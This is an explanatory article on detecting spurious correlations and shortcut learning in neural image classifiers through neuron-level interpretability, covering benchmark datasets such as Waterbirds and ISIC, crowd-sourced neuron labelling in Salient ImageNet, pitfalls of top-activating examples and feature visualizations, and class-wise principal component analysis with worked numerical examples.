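# Detecting confounds and spurious correlations in neural networks with neuron-level interpretability

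## What spurious correlations are and what a neuron can show about them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and a feature of the input that is not part of what the label means. Training an image classifier consists of adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes the labelled object from its background. If most ducks in the training set are on lakes, the lake predicts the label "duck" nearly as well as the bill does, and a network can reach high accuracy by relying on the background.

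The bill is a core feature, an input feature that is part of the label's meaning. The lake is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of its meaning. A network that bases its decisions on the lake has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. The spurious correlation is a property of the data, and not every network trained on that data will necessarily learn the shortcut.

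Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, trace spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from data collection, for instance if every waterbird photograph carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. Networks learn both kinds because labels don't indicate why an image belongs to a class, and training tends to favour whichever predictive feature is easier to learn or less noisy. Networks can also learn rare cues. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, found that one to three images with an artificial pattern, among 50,000 or more, can be enough to teach a network to associate the pattern with a class.

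### Two senses of "confound", and several of "spurious"

A confound (or confounder), in the strict causal sense, is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the moon, whose phase governs both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and brightness therefore correlate, though changing the tide would not change the brightness. Steinmann and colleagues analyse the bird example in the same causal terms. A bird's appearance and abilities influence where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird, so the confounder is the bird's characteristics, and the watery background is one of their effects.

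Many machine-learning papers instead call the background itself the confounder. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024), for example, uses "confounding concepts" loosely for any concepts entangled with the label. Steinmann and colleagues recommend using "shortcut" for this loose sense and keeping "confounder" for common causes.

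The meaning of "spurious" has also drifted. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) describes as either a coincidence or the product of an external variable. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. Far more papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to hold on new data (44%) or is irrelevant to the task (36%), and smaller shares did so because it does harm or because a human would not use it. A correlation can be spurious by one of these criteria and not by another. For example, night-time brightness predicts the tides usefully and will continue to, even though the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. The definition based on what the label means is closest to the relevance criterion.

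### Four data sets with a known cue

To test a detection method, researchers need data in which they already know the cue. Four data sets recur.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the test images, each type appears equally often on both backgrounds. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

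A fully trained standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by the size of each group in the training data, so the rare groups barely affect it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) give results by group in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, which show which groups the errors fall in. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, once with the usual 5% of birds on the mismatched background and once with 50%, which removes the correlation.

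| Group | Images in the original training set | Accuracy, 5% mismatched | Accuracy, 50% mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,518 | 99% | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 185 | 78% | 98% |
| Waterbird on land | 55 | 46% | 84% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,037 | 91% | 83% |

The same waterbirds appear on both backgrounds in this test, so the drop from 91% to 46% comes from the background alone. On test images mixed in the same proportions as the training set, the four figures in the 5% column would average about 96%, which would not reveal the problem.

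Le and colleagues also trained a network on images with no mismatched birds. It correctly classified 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land, which is worse than chance. If it had used only the background, it would have scored roughly 6% and 1%, judging by its answers on matching backgrounds. The network therefore still used the birds to some extent, and it evidently contained both core and spurious features.

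Worst-group accuracy has an obvious price, which is that someone must have labelled the background of every test image. It is also blind to variation inside a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one training method with excellent worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds dropped by about 34.7% once the mix of species within the minority group changed. (The same paper includes results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so some of the original birds carry the wrong one.)

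CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, a little under 1%. Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 94.8% on CelebA, but only 41.1% in the worst group.

ISIC (International Skin Imaging Collaboration) is a dataset of photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, some of which include a coloured calibration patch beside the lesion. In the version that Le and colleagues used, 5,526 of the 11,840 benign training images (47%) contain a patch and none of the 1,571 malignant ones does, so they created the "malignant with patch" group for the test by inserting patches artificially. Their ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021)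 reports an earlier experiment in which removing the patches left a network sorting benign images more or less at random.

ISIC is messier than Waterbirds because nobody designed its correlation. Rulers, surgical marks and black borders may act as further cues. According to *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), images with patches are also consistently at a lower scale, which perhaps makes them easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch.

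dSprites, at the other extreme, is a set of about 700,000 small synthetic images, each showing one white shape on black. Shape and position are independent in the original set. O'Mahony and colleagues sampled biased training sets from it in which squares tend to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The task is to name the shape. Because the experimenters set the strength of the bias, they can compare networks that differ only in how reliably position predicted shape during training, which real photographs rarely allow.

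### Neurons and logits

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so each filter produces many values. For these layers, "a neuron" means one channel (the responses of one filter), and its activation is those values pooled into a single number.

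The penultimate layer is the last one before the class scores. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, it has 2,048 neurons. The raw score of a class, before conversion to a probability, is its logit, and it follows from the penultimate activations by plain arithmetic:

logit of class *k* = sum over neurons *j* of (weight *kj* × activation *j*) + constant *k*

The weight *kj* is fixed after training, and there is one for each pair of class and neuron. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Since the logit is computed for each input, it also counts as the activation of that class's output neuron.

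As an invented example of a spurious feature in this sum, suppose one neuron responds to water, with activation 2 on a lake scene and weight 1.5 towards "waterbird", and another responds to webbed feet, with activation 1 and weight 2. Water then adds 3 to the waterbird logit and the feet add 2. If the same bird is shown on land, the water term drops to zero and the logit falls by 3, which may be enough for the model to predict "landbird" even though the webbed feet are still visible.

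This decomposition is exact, which is why so much work on spurious features focuses on the penultimate layer. But it divides the score among neurons, and real neurons rarely correspond to one thing in the picture as neatly as the two just described. One neuron may respond to both water and feet, and the response to water may be spread over many neurons, none of which looks like a water detector on its own. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons treated as one unit.

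Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributes to an output or to a neuron's activation, and usually display the scores as a heatmap over the image. If the heatmap for "waterbird" is bright over the lake, the method has attributed much of the "waterbird" output to the lake.

Ablation means setting a neuron, a direction or a weight to zero (or to another fixed value) and measuring what changes. If ablating a part of the network stops it from mistaking waterbirds on land for landbirds, that part contributed to the mistake.

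A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as "water in the background", from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new images, the activations carry information about the property, whether or not the network's output depends on that information.

### Encoded, used, sufficient, spurious

An experimenter can put four questions about a feature, and much confusion comes from answering one of them and claiming another.

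A network encodes a feature if one can read the feature from its activations. O'Mahony and colleagues compared penultimate-layer activations across test images in a dSprites network whose position cue held for about 60% of the training data. Images with the shape in a similar place had somewhat similar activations, a pattern that did not appear in a network trained without bias. However, the position cue had not hurt the biased network. Accuracy on an unbiased test set was higher at mild levels of bias than with no bias, so finding position in the activations was not evidence of damage.

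A network uses a feature if changing the feature changes the output. One can change the feature in the input, for example by replacing the lake behind a waterbird with a forest, or inside the network, by ablation.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a spurious feature "harmful" if it is sufficient to trigger a class when the class object is absent, as when a photograph of a bird feeder with no bird in it is classified as "hummingbird". The paper calls a feature spurious only if the classifier has picked it up, and a misleading cue that the network ignores is just "correlated". It also points out that people use context to become more confident in a judgement, and that a cue that only changes the score slightly may do no immediate harm. If a feature is sufficient to trigger the class, the network uses it, and any feature the network uses must be encoded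 somewhere. But a network can encode a feature without using it, and can use a feature that isn't sufficient to trigger the class.

Activations can't show whether a feature is spurious, however completely one understands them, because that depends on the classifier's purpose, which is not part of the network. Suppose every waterbird in a training set stood on water and every landbird on land. The labels for "waterbird" and "water scene" would then be identical for every image. If one developer wanted a bird classifier and another wanted a habitat classifier, the same settings would give them networks with identical weights and activations. Yet the background would be a spurious feature for the first developer and the core feature for the second.

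Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, write that "domain expertise is ultimately required" to judge a signal spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed mathematically that unless the data come divided by condition, learning invariant features is impossible without further assumptions or information. Invariant features are those whose relation to the label stays the same as conditions vary. Bell and Wang give an example from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which a picture labelled "tench" shows an angler posing with a fish. The label set they discuss has "tench" but neither "angler" nor "person", so the human in the picture becomes a spurious feature of the fish.

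Some automatic detectors need no human input about the task. Steinmann and colleagues explain that these detectors rely instead on an assumption, commonly that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features, or that a minority of examples lacks the spurious cue. These assumptions are reasonable but can fail, since networks sometimes adopt a spurious feature that is no easier to learn than the core one.

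### Confirming a suspicion and discovering an unknown cue

Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. If a colleague had warned her about tags, she could test that suspicion by computing heatmaps on tagged X-rays for the diagnosis associated with the tag and checking whether they highlight it, or by adding tags to other X-rays and counting how many diagnoses change.

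Without the warning she has to discover the cue herself, and she can follow almost none of that procedure, because she does not know which images to collect or which diagnosis to examine. The images she has may not contain any tags. Even if a heatmap highlights the tag or a neuron responds to it, she has to notice this among hundreds of other results and recognise that the tag has no bearing on arthritis.

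Some tools can only confirm a cue that someone already suspects. Training a probe for water requires images labelled for water, and computing worst-group accuracy requires the groups to be defined. Other methods, such as looking through the images that most activate a neuron, require no prior suspicion, but a person must still name what the images have in common. The four data sets complicate the comparison, because everyone who experiments on Waterbirds already knows about the backgrounds. Finding the backgrounds does not show that a method can discover an unknown cue unless the experimenters kept that knowledge from the method and from whoever interpreted its output.

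## Judging single neurons by the images that activate them most

The most common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect its top-activating examples, the images in a dataset on which its activation is highest, and ask people what they have in common. To find spurious features, people also judge whether what the images share belongs to the class. For example, if a neuron with a large positive weight towards "hummingbird" activates most on photographs of bird feeders, the feature is spurious because a feeder is not part of a hummingbird.

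The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet connects 2,048 penultimate-layer neurons to 1,000 classes through about two million weights, too many for a person to inspect. To narrow the search, one can either retrain the last layer so that each class depends on few neurons, or leave the network unchanged and rank the neurons by importance.

### Sparse decision layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, took the first route. They kept the neurons of a trained network and replaced only its final layer, fitting the new weights with the elastic net, a form of regression that minimises

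prediction error + λ × [(1 − α)/2 × sum of squared weights + α × sum of absolute weights]

The penalty on absolute weights makes a weight exactly zero unless keeping it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger λ therefore leaves fewer neurons per class. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 neurons per class were enough for a comparably accurate classifier. The sparse version the researchers studied scored 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for the original.

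Someone who inspects only the ten neurons with the largest weights for a class in an ordinary final layer misses much of what decides the prediction. When Wong and colleagues deleted all but the ten largest weights for each class, the original network's accuracy fell to 58.5%, while the sparse network still reached 69.8%.

To search for spurious cues, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. From each version of an ordinary ResNet-50, they drew 1,000 pairs of classes that both gave substantial weight to the same neuron. For each pair, five workers saw the class names and the three images from each class that activated the neuron most. Each worker said whether all six images shared a pattern, described it, and judged for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings.

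The second class helps narrow down what activates the neuron. Three photographs of baseball players might share caps, grass, faces and a fence, any of which could activate it. Three more images from an unrelated class will usually lack most of these features.

Workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse network than for the original, though they judged a smaller fraction of the patterns to be spurious. The spurious patterns included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". The researchers then edited fences and water into pictures of other things, and the sparse network changed its predictions to "ballplayer" and "snorkel". These edits showed that the cues were sufficient to trigger the predictions, which the workers' judgements alone could not establish.

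The original network changed its prediction only in some of these cases. The sparse layer is a new classifier built on the original network's neurons, so a cue that matters to it may not matter equally to the original. Another experiment used a comment filter that its developers had already trained to be less biased. Here the researchers averaged word importance over a whole validation set instead of reading top examples, and found that the sparse layer's neurons for "non-toxic" responded to many words for religions and other identity groups. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the prediction to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2% of the time with the original one, so most of the effect carried over in this case.

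### Salient ImageNet: choosing the neurons

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, took the second route. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in whichever way most increases the network's error, and trains the network on the altered version. Here, the alterations could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3. Earlier work had found that neurons in the penultimate layer of such "robust" networks often correspond to things a person can recognise, and that changing an image to raise one neuron's activation produces visible changes. In an ordinary network, the same procedure often produces noise. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with the same limit scored 61.2% on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% for an ordinary one.

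For each class they ranked the neurons by the following quantity:

importance of neuron *j* for class *i* = mean activation of *j* × weight *ij*

The mean runs over the training images that the network assigns to class *i*. The result is the average amount that neuron *j* adds to the logit of class *i*. Here is an invented example for the class "drake" (a male duck):

| Neuron responds to | Mean activation | Weight | Importance |
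| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Green head | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Reeds | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

Water ranks first, despite having the smallest weight, because it is present in so many images. Suppose the reeds neuron has an activation of 2 on one image in twenty and zero on the rest, which gives the mean of 0.1. On the images with reeds, it adds 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 to the logit, four times water's average contribution, yet its importance is still the lowest of the three.

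This matters because Singla and Feizi kept only the five most important neurons for each class. A cue that decides the prediction in a few images and is missing from the others can easily rank below fifth, and then nobody looks at it. Such cues are plausible, since Yang and colleagues needed only a few examples to teach a network one. Singla and Feizi's results also suggest that five is too few. They found at least 19 spurious neurons at each rank, and these were more common at ranks four and five than at higher ranks.

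The formula does have an advantage over an earlier method, which picked neurons whose activations predicted the network's mistakes. If the background leads the network to the right answer on every available image, the earlier method has no mistakes to work from, but the background's average contribution to the logit is still large.

### Salient ImageNet: what the workers saw and decided

The study covered 232 classes, giving 1,160 pairs of neuron and class. For each pair, workers saw the five images that most activated the neuron, chosen from those the network assigned to the class. Below each image, a heatmap showed where the neuron was most active. The heatmap was the neuron's activations across the image before pooling, scaled up to the size of the image.

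Workers also saw a "feature attack" for each image, a version the researchers had modified in 25 small steps to increase the neuron's activation. A feature attack helps when a heatmap covers two things. For one neuron, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the feature attack amplified the wires. Workers relied mainly on the heatmaps, though. The instructions recommended feature attacks only for unclear cases, and in their written reasons the workers used "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" 29 times.

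Five workers saw the images beside a description of the class with three ordinary examples. They judged whether the highlighted region showed the main object, a separate object or the background. A neuron counted as spurious for the class if a majority chose a separate object or the background.

By this rule, 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs (14%) were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes (40%) had at least one spurious neuron. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Some pairs of classes shared a cue, which helps explain why networks confuse them. For example, tree branches were a cue for both the titi (a monkey) and the junco (a bird). The percentages do not describe ImageNet as a whole, because the researchers chose classes on which networks did especially well or badly.

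Singla and Feizi used judgments of five images to label many more. For every pair, they took the 65 images of the class with the highest activations, about 5% of its training images, and used the heatmaps as masks over the cue. To check that the neuron still responded to the same thing at lower activations, they showed workers the top five and the bottom five of the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons (95%), a majority said that both sets of heatmaps focused on the same thing. The 95% is a share of neurons, not images, and even the bottom five images are in the top 5% of the class. A later method, spuriosity rankings, also ordered the remaining images.

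### Do ordinary networks use the same cues?

The evidence so far comes from a robust network that few people would deploy. To test ordinary networks, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the masked regions and measured how much accuracy fell. They used noise instead of blacking the regions out because networks seldom see black patches in training and might fail for that reason alone. The noise was mild enough that the content stayed recognisable.

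An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of drakes correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Across four ordinary networks, the average drop in accuracy was about the same for both kinds of region.

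In these results, cues found in a robust network often matter in ordinary ones, but not always. For "bullet train", the most important neuron in the robust network was spurious, yet adding noise to its region lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 1.5 points. A neuron's importance can also vary widely between classes. Neuron 925 was spurious for both "hippopotamus" and "black swan", but with noise on its region, accuracy fell by 27.7 points for "hippopotamus" and 4.6 for "black swan". Each pair of class and neuron therefore needs to be tested on the network that will be used.

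A loss of accuracy is also slightly ambiguous, because noise disturbs a region without removing what is there. The loss shows that the prediction is sensitive to that part of the image, but it doesn't quite prove that water counted as evidence for "drake". Singla and Feizi ruled out one alternative explanation, that the spurious regions had received more noise in total, by repeating the comparison with equal amounts and finding similar trends.

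Their paper criticises Wong and colleagues on two points. The first, that workers without heatmaps may pick the wrong pattern when six images share several, is plausible. The second, that the earlier method cannot be used on ordinary networks, is less convincing because the crowd study described above used an ordinary network.

### What workers get wrong

Whether a neuron counts as spurious depends on exactly what workers are asked. In a first trial, Singla and Feizi defined spurious features as those one could remove without changing the label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. In the final version, Singla and Feizi asked workers whether the feature was part of the object.

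Workers also make plain mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured an error rate of about 13% among Mechanical Turk workers asked whether an image contained a clear concept, such as a lizard. If five workers erred independently at that rate, their majority would be wrong a little under 2% of the time. Because most neurons in Salient ImageNet were core, even that rate could noticeably affect the list of spurious ones. About 18 of every 1,000 core neurons would be wrongly labeled spurious, which is a sizable share of a list of 160. Real errors are probably not independent, because an ambiguous heatmap can mislead all five workers.

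More workers would not help with cues that don't occupy a separate region of the image. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may not work for gender or race, which heatmaps and feature attacks cannot display. In CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature for blond hair, the heatmap for a neuron that responds to male faces would highlight a face. A worker would see that the face is part of the person and would most likely label the neuron as core.

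### Feature visualizations can mislead

Feature attacks are a type of feature visualization, in which a program generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, usually starting from random noise. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that such images can be unrelated to how a neuron responds to photographs.

They first built networks to demonstrate this. They inserted a small circuit into Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, with a detector that tells photographs from synthetic images. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of, for example, a feather neuron. When the input is synthetic, it passes on the response of a different neuron, so the visualization of the "feather" neuron might show a donut. They did this to every neuron in the last layer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.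 With a second trick, they gave all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations without reducing accuracy.

Few networks have been sabotaged like this, so the test on an unmodified Inception-V1 is more relevant. If a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those for cat photographs only about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose in the last third.

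Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for an arbitrary neural network, you can't predict a neuron's activation on other inputs just from knowing its highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. You can't even tell whether the activation on another input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is because for any function there is another with the same two extremes and very different values in between. Guarantees require strong knowledge about the function, for example that it is constant.

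Some of this criticism may not apply to Salient ImageNet, because its feature attacks start from real photographs and use a robust network, and the check on Inception-V1 covered neither condition. The workers also had unmodified photographs and relied mainly on heatmaps. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualizations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining them with real examples. They add that someone with access to the network can also manipulate which real examples activate a neuron most. Following up a feature attack that suggests "wires" with an experiment on wires is consistent with their advice. The theorem is harder to set aside, because a neuron's top five photographs also come from one end of its activation range.

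### One neuron, different meanings on different datasets

Real examples can also mislead when nobody has tampered with anything. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and treated each number as the activation of a neuron. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it reported events and began with a date, and the sentences from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or case. Each set on its own would have suggested that the neuron had a clear and simple meaning.

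Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators looked at the ten top sentences for each neuron in a sample, without knowing whether they had a top set or a random one, and both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets. Even the top sentences for random directions, which weight all the neurons arbitrarily, had a pattern 82% of the time, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sentences.

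Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow kind of language, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the few sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be about the same thing, whatever the direction represents. Third, people differ in how readily they find patterns. One annotator found about one pattern for every two directions, and another found more than one per direction.

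The paper recommends repeating any interpretation on several datasets. It also found some neurons with a stable meaning. For about 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. Such a trend would appear by chance in a single dataset 1.7% of the time, and far less often in all four.

The objection has less force for spurious correlations. Singla and Feizi only needed to know what a neuron responds to in images of one class, in the dataset that created the correlation, and they could then test the answer with noise. The objection applies again when someone uses the label "water neuron" for another class or for photographs from a different source. The result for random directions is also a reason to doubt that single neurons are special. Neuhaus and colleagues share this doubt and combine neurons instead.

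### What the top images leave out

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested verbal explanations of neurons, often machine-written, that describe the top examples. The results apply equally to a person who looks at five images and writes down "water". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that top examples show what correlates with a neuron's activation, not what causes it, so they cannot be relied on alone.

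 The noise test and the edited fences and water address that complaint, since both change the image and measure the effect.

Top examples also test an explanation in only one direction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that a good explanation describes both which inputs activate a neuron highly and which do not. If a neuron's explanation is "water", raters who see only its top images can confirm that those images contain water, but they can't notice that hundreds of other images with water leave the neuron inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore had workers label images from the whole range of activations and calculated how well each explanation correlated with the neuron's activity. They compared five methods for generating explanations on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet networks. The best method averaged a correlation of 0.19, and the other four averaged between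 0.12 and 0.16. The researchers think the best method probably led because it was the only one fitted to the full range of activations.

Some evidence supports using top examples. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared explanations based on five of a neuron's top 20 samples with those based on five random samples. For neurons that respond to text, explanations from top samples scored 0.240 and those from random samples scored 0.149. Other types of neuron showed smaller gaps in the same direction. But the scoring also used samples from the top 20, which favours explanations that fit only top samples.

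Five images may also be too few to show everything that strongly activates a neuron. *DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. If the five images that activated it most all showed dogs, a worker would not learn that it also responds to violins and oceans. *DUNE* notes that a larger set of top examples may capture more of such a mixture.

Looking at more top-activating images will not reveal a cue whose absence activates a neuron. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" had a negative weight on green, but its top-activating patches showed only red and blue pixels. Larger networks behave similarly. The researchers pasted a small patch into a corner of the 100 images that most activated each neuron in the penultimate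 layer of a ResNet-50. A random patch lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while a patch from the images that activated the neuron least lowered it to 0.03.

They then gave every benign lesion in a version of ISIC an artificial coloured patch and trained a network with a penalty for relying on the patch as evidence for "benign". The network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. The top images for "malignant" would be lesions without patches, so a worker would have nothing to point at. Hesse and colleagues recommend also looking at the least activating images and extending the penalty to the "malignant" output. Extending the penalty raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch to 43%. They consider the network largely free of the bias, but the gap between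 43% and 88% suggests that much of it remained.

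## Combining neurons into directions

Inspecting neurons one at a time works best if each neuron responds to a single thing and no two neurons respond to the same thing. Both conditions often fail. A ResNet-50 has only about two penultimate-layer neurons per ImageNet class, so one neuron is often used for several classes. In Salient ImageNet, some neurons were labeled core for one class and spurious for another, and the images for the two classes looked quite different.

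The top-ranked neurons for a class can also duplicate each other. Neuhaus and colleagues found that three of the five neurons Salient ImageNet ranked highest for "badger" had exactly the same five top-activating images. For "groom", four of the five had very similar images, yet the workers had labeled three of these neurons spurious and one core. Someone who checks five neurons per class may therefore see only two or three different features and never reach the neuron that responds to the cue.

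A direction can avoid both problems. If neurons A and B both respond to bird feeders, but A also responds to sky and B to leaves, their sum will correlate with feeders more strongly than either neuron does. However, researchers need a principle for choosing which directions to inspect, because there are infinitely many and Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even random ones seem to have a pattern in their top examples.

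### Class-wise neural PCA

Neuhaus and colleagues choose directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. They apply it to the training images of one class at a time. A cue present in only part of a class makes those images differ consistently from the rest, and PCA is likely to pick up the difference.

They first multiply each neuron's activation by its weight towards the class, which gives the neuron's contribution to the logit. From each contribution they subtract its average over the training images of the class. They then compute the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of contributions varies together, and take its eigenvectors. These are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The first captures the most variance, and each later one captures the most of what remains. Each eigenvector *v* defines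 a component, and the component contributes the following amount to the logit:

contribution of the component = (sum of the entries of *v*) × (projection of the centred neuron contributions onto *v*)

The logit is then

logit = sum of all component contributions + sum of the average neuron contributions + constant

This is exact, like the sum over neurons. Only the first term depends on the image.

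In this invented example, "hummingbird" depends on two neurons. Neuron A has weight 1, neuron B has weight 2, and the class has four training photographs.

| Photograph | Activations (A, B) | Contributions (A, B) | Minus the average (10, 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird at a feeder | 18, 7 | 18, 14 | +8, +6 |
| Bird on a plain background | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | −8, −6 |
| Bird against the sky | 13, 2 | 13, 4 | +3, −4 |
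| Bird among leaves | 7, 6 | 7, 12 | −3, +4 |

Summing the products of the last column gives 146 for A with itself, 104 for B with itself and 72 for A with B. The matrix of these sums has eigenvectors (0.8, 0.6), with eigenvalue 200, and (−0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 50. The first component separates the feeder from the plain background and is zero for the sky and the leaves. Neuron A alone would be a less clear indicator of the feeder, because the sky also activates it more than average. The second component separates the leaves from the sky.

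A new photograph of a feeder among leaves has activations 15 and 9. The contributions are 15 and 18, or +5 and +10 after subtracting the average. The projection onto the first eigenvector is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, and the entries of that eigenvector sum to 1.4, so the first component contributes 14. The second has a projection of 5 and a sum of 0.2, so it contributes 1. The average contributions sum to 18. If the constant is −6, the components give a logit of 14 + 1 + 18 − 6 = 27, the same as adding up the neurons (15 + 18 − 6). A component's influence on the logit depends on the sum of its eigenvector's entries as well as on its variance. If the entries sum to zero, the component can't change the logit, however much the images vary along it.

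Ranking neurons by their mean contribution, as Salient ImageNet does, can miss rare cues such as the reeds in the earlier "drake" example, which added 2.4 to the logit on one image in twenty. If water adds 0.8 on three quarters of the images and nothing on the others, its variance is 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the reeds, so a ranking by variance would rank the reeds above water. However, ranking by variance misses a cue that contributes the same amount to every training image of a class. Such a cue has no variance, so it ends up in the fixed part of the logit and does not appear in any component.

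### From components to a list of spurious features

A ResNet-50 has as many components as penultimate neurons, but their variance falls off quickly. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 with the most variance for each class and generated an image for each one. They started from a uniform grey image and changed it in 200 steps to maximise the component's contribution, staying within a Euclidean distance of 30 from the grey image. Because the starting image is blank, any feeder that appears comes from what the network has learned. The feature attacks in Salient ImageNet start from a photograph, so they may only amplify a cue that was already there. Both methods require an adversarially robust network.

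From the 128 components, they selected the ten whose pictures the network gave the highest probability of belonging to the class. The optimisation had targeted only the component's contribution, not this probability. If the network confidently classifies a picture of a feeder without a bird as a hummingbird, the feeder alone may well be enough to trigger the class.

A machine-learning researcher then judged the ten components for each class. For each component, the researcher saw the generated picture, the five training images of the class with the largest contributions, and heatmaps from GradCAM, a feature attribution method. A component counted as spurious if it met three conditions:

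- the generated picture mainly showed something that does not belong to the class
- the five training images consistently showed the same thing
- the heatmaps lay mostly outside the class object

Each class took about 45 seconds, so all 1,000 took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them and removed any the two disagreed on, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes. The second check could only remove components, so it could not catch cues that the researcher had missed.

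### The hummingbird and the bird feeder

For "hummingbird", the second component corresponded to the bird feeder. The generated picture showed a feeder and no bird. About 15% of the training images of the class show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

Neuhaus and colleagues repeated the analysis on the robust network that Singla and Feizi had used. The feeder again appeared among the top five components, but the top five neurons had similar images and did not reveal it. Since the network was the same, its activations contained the information in both cases. However, the comparison changed two things, because the components combine neurons and also capture variation around the mean. Determining which change exposed the feeder would require ranking single neurons by variance as well.

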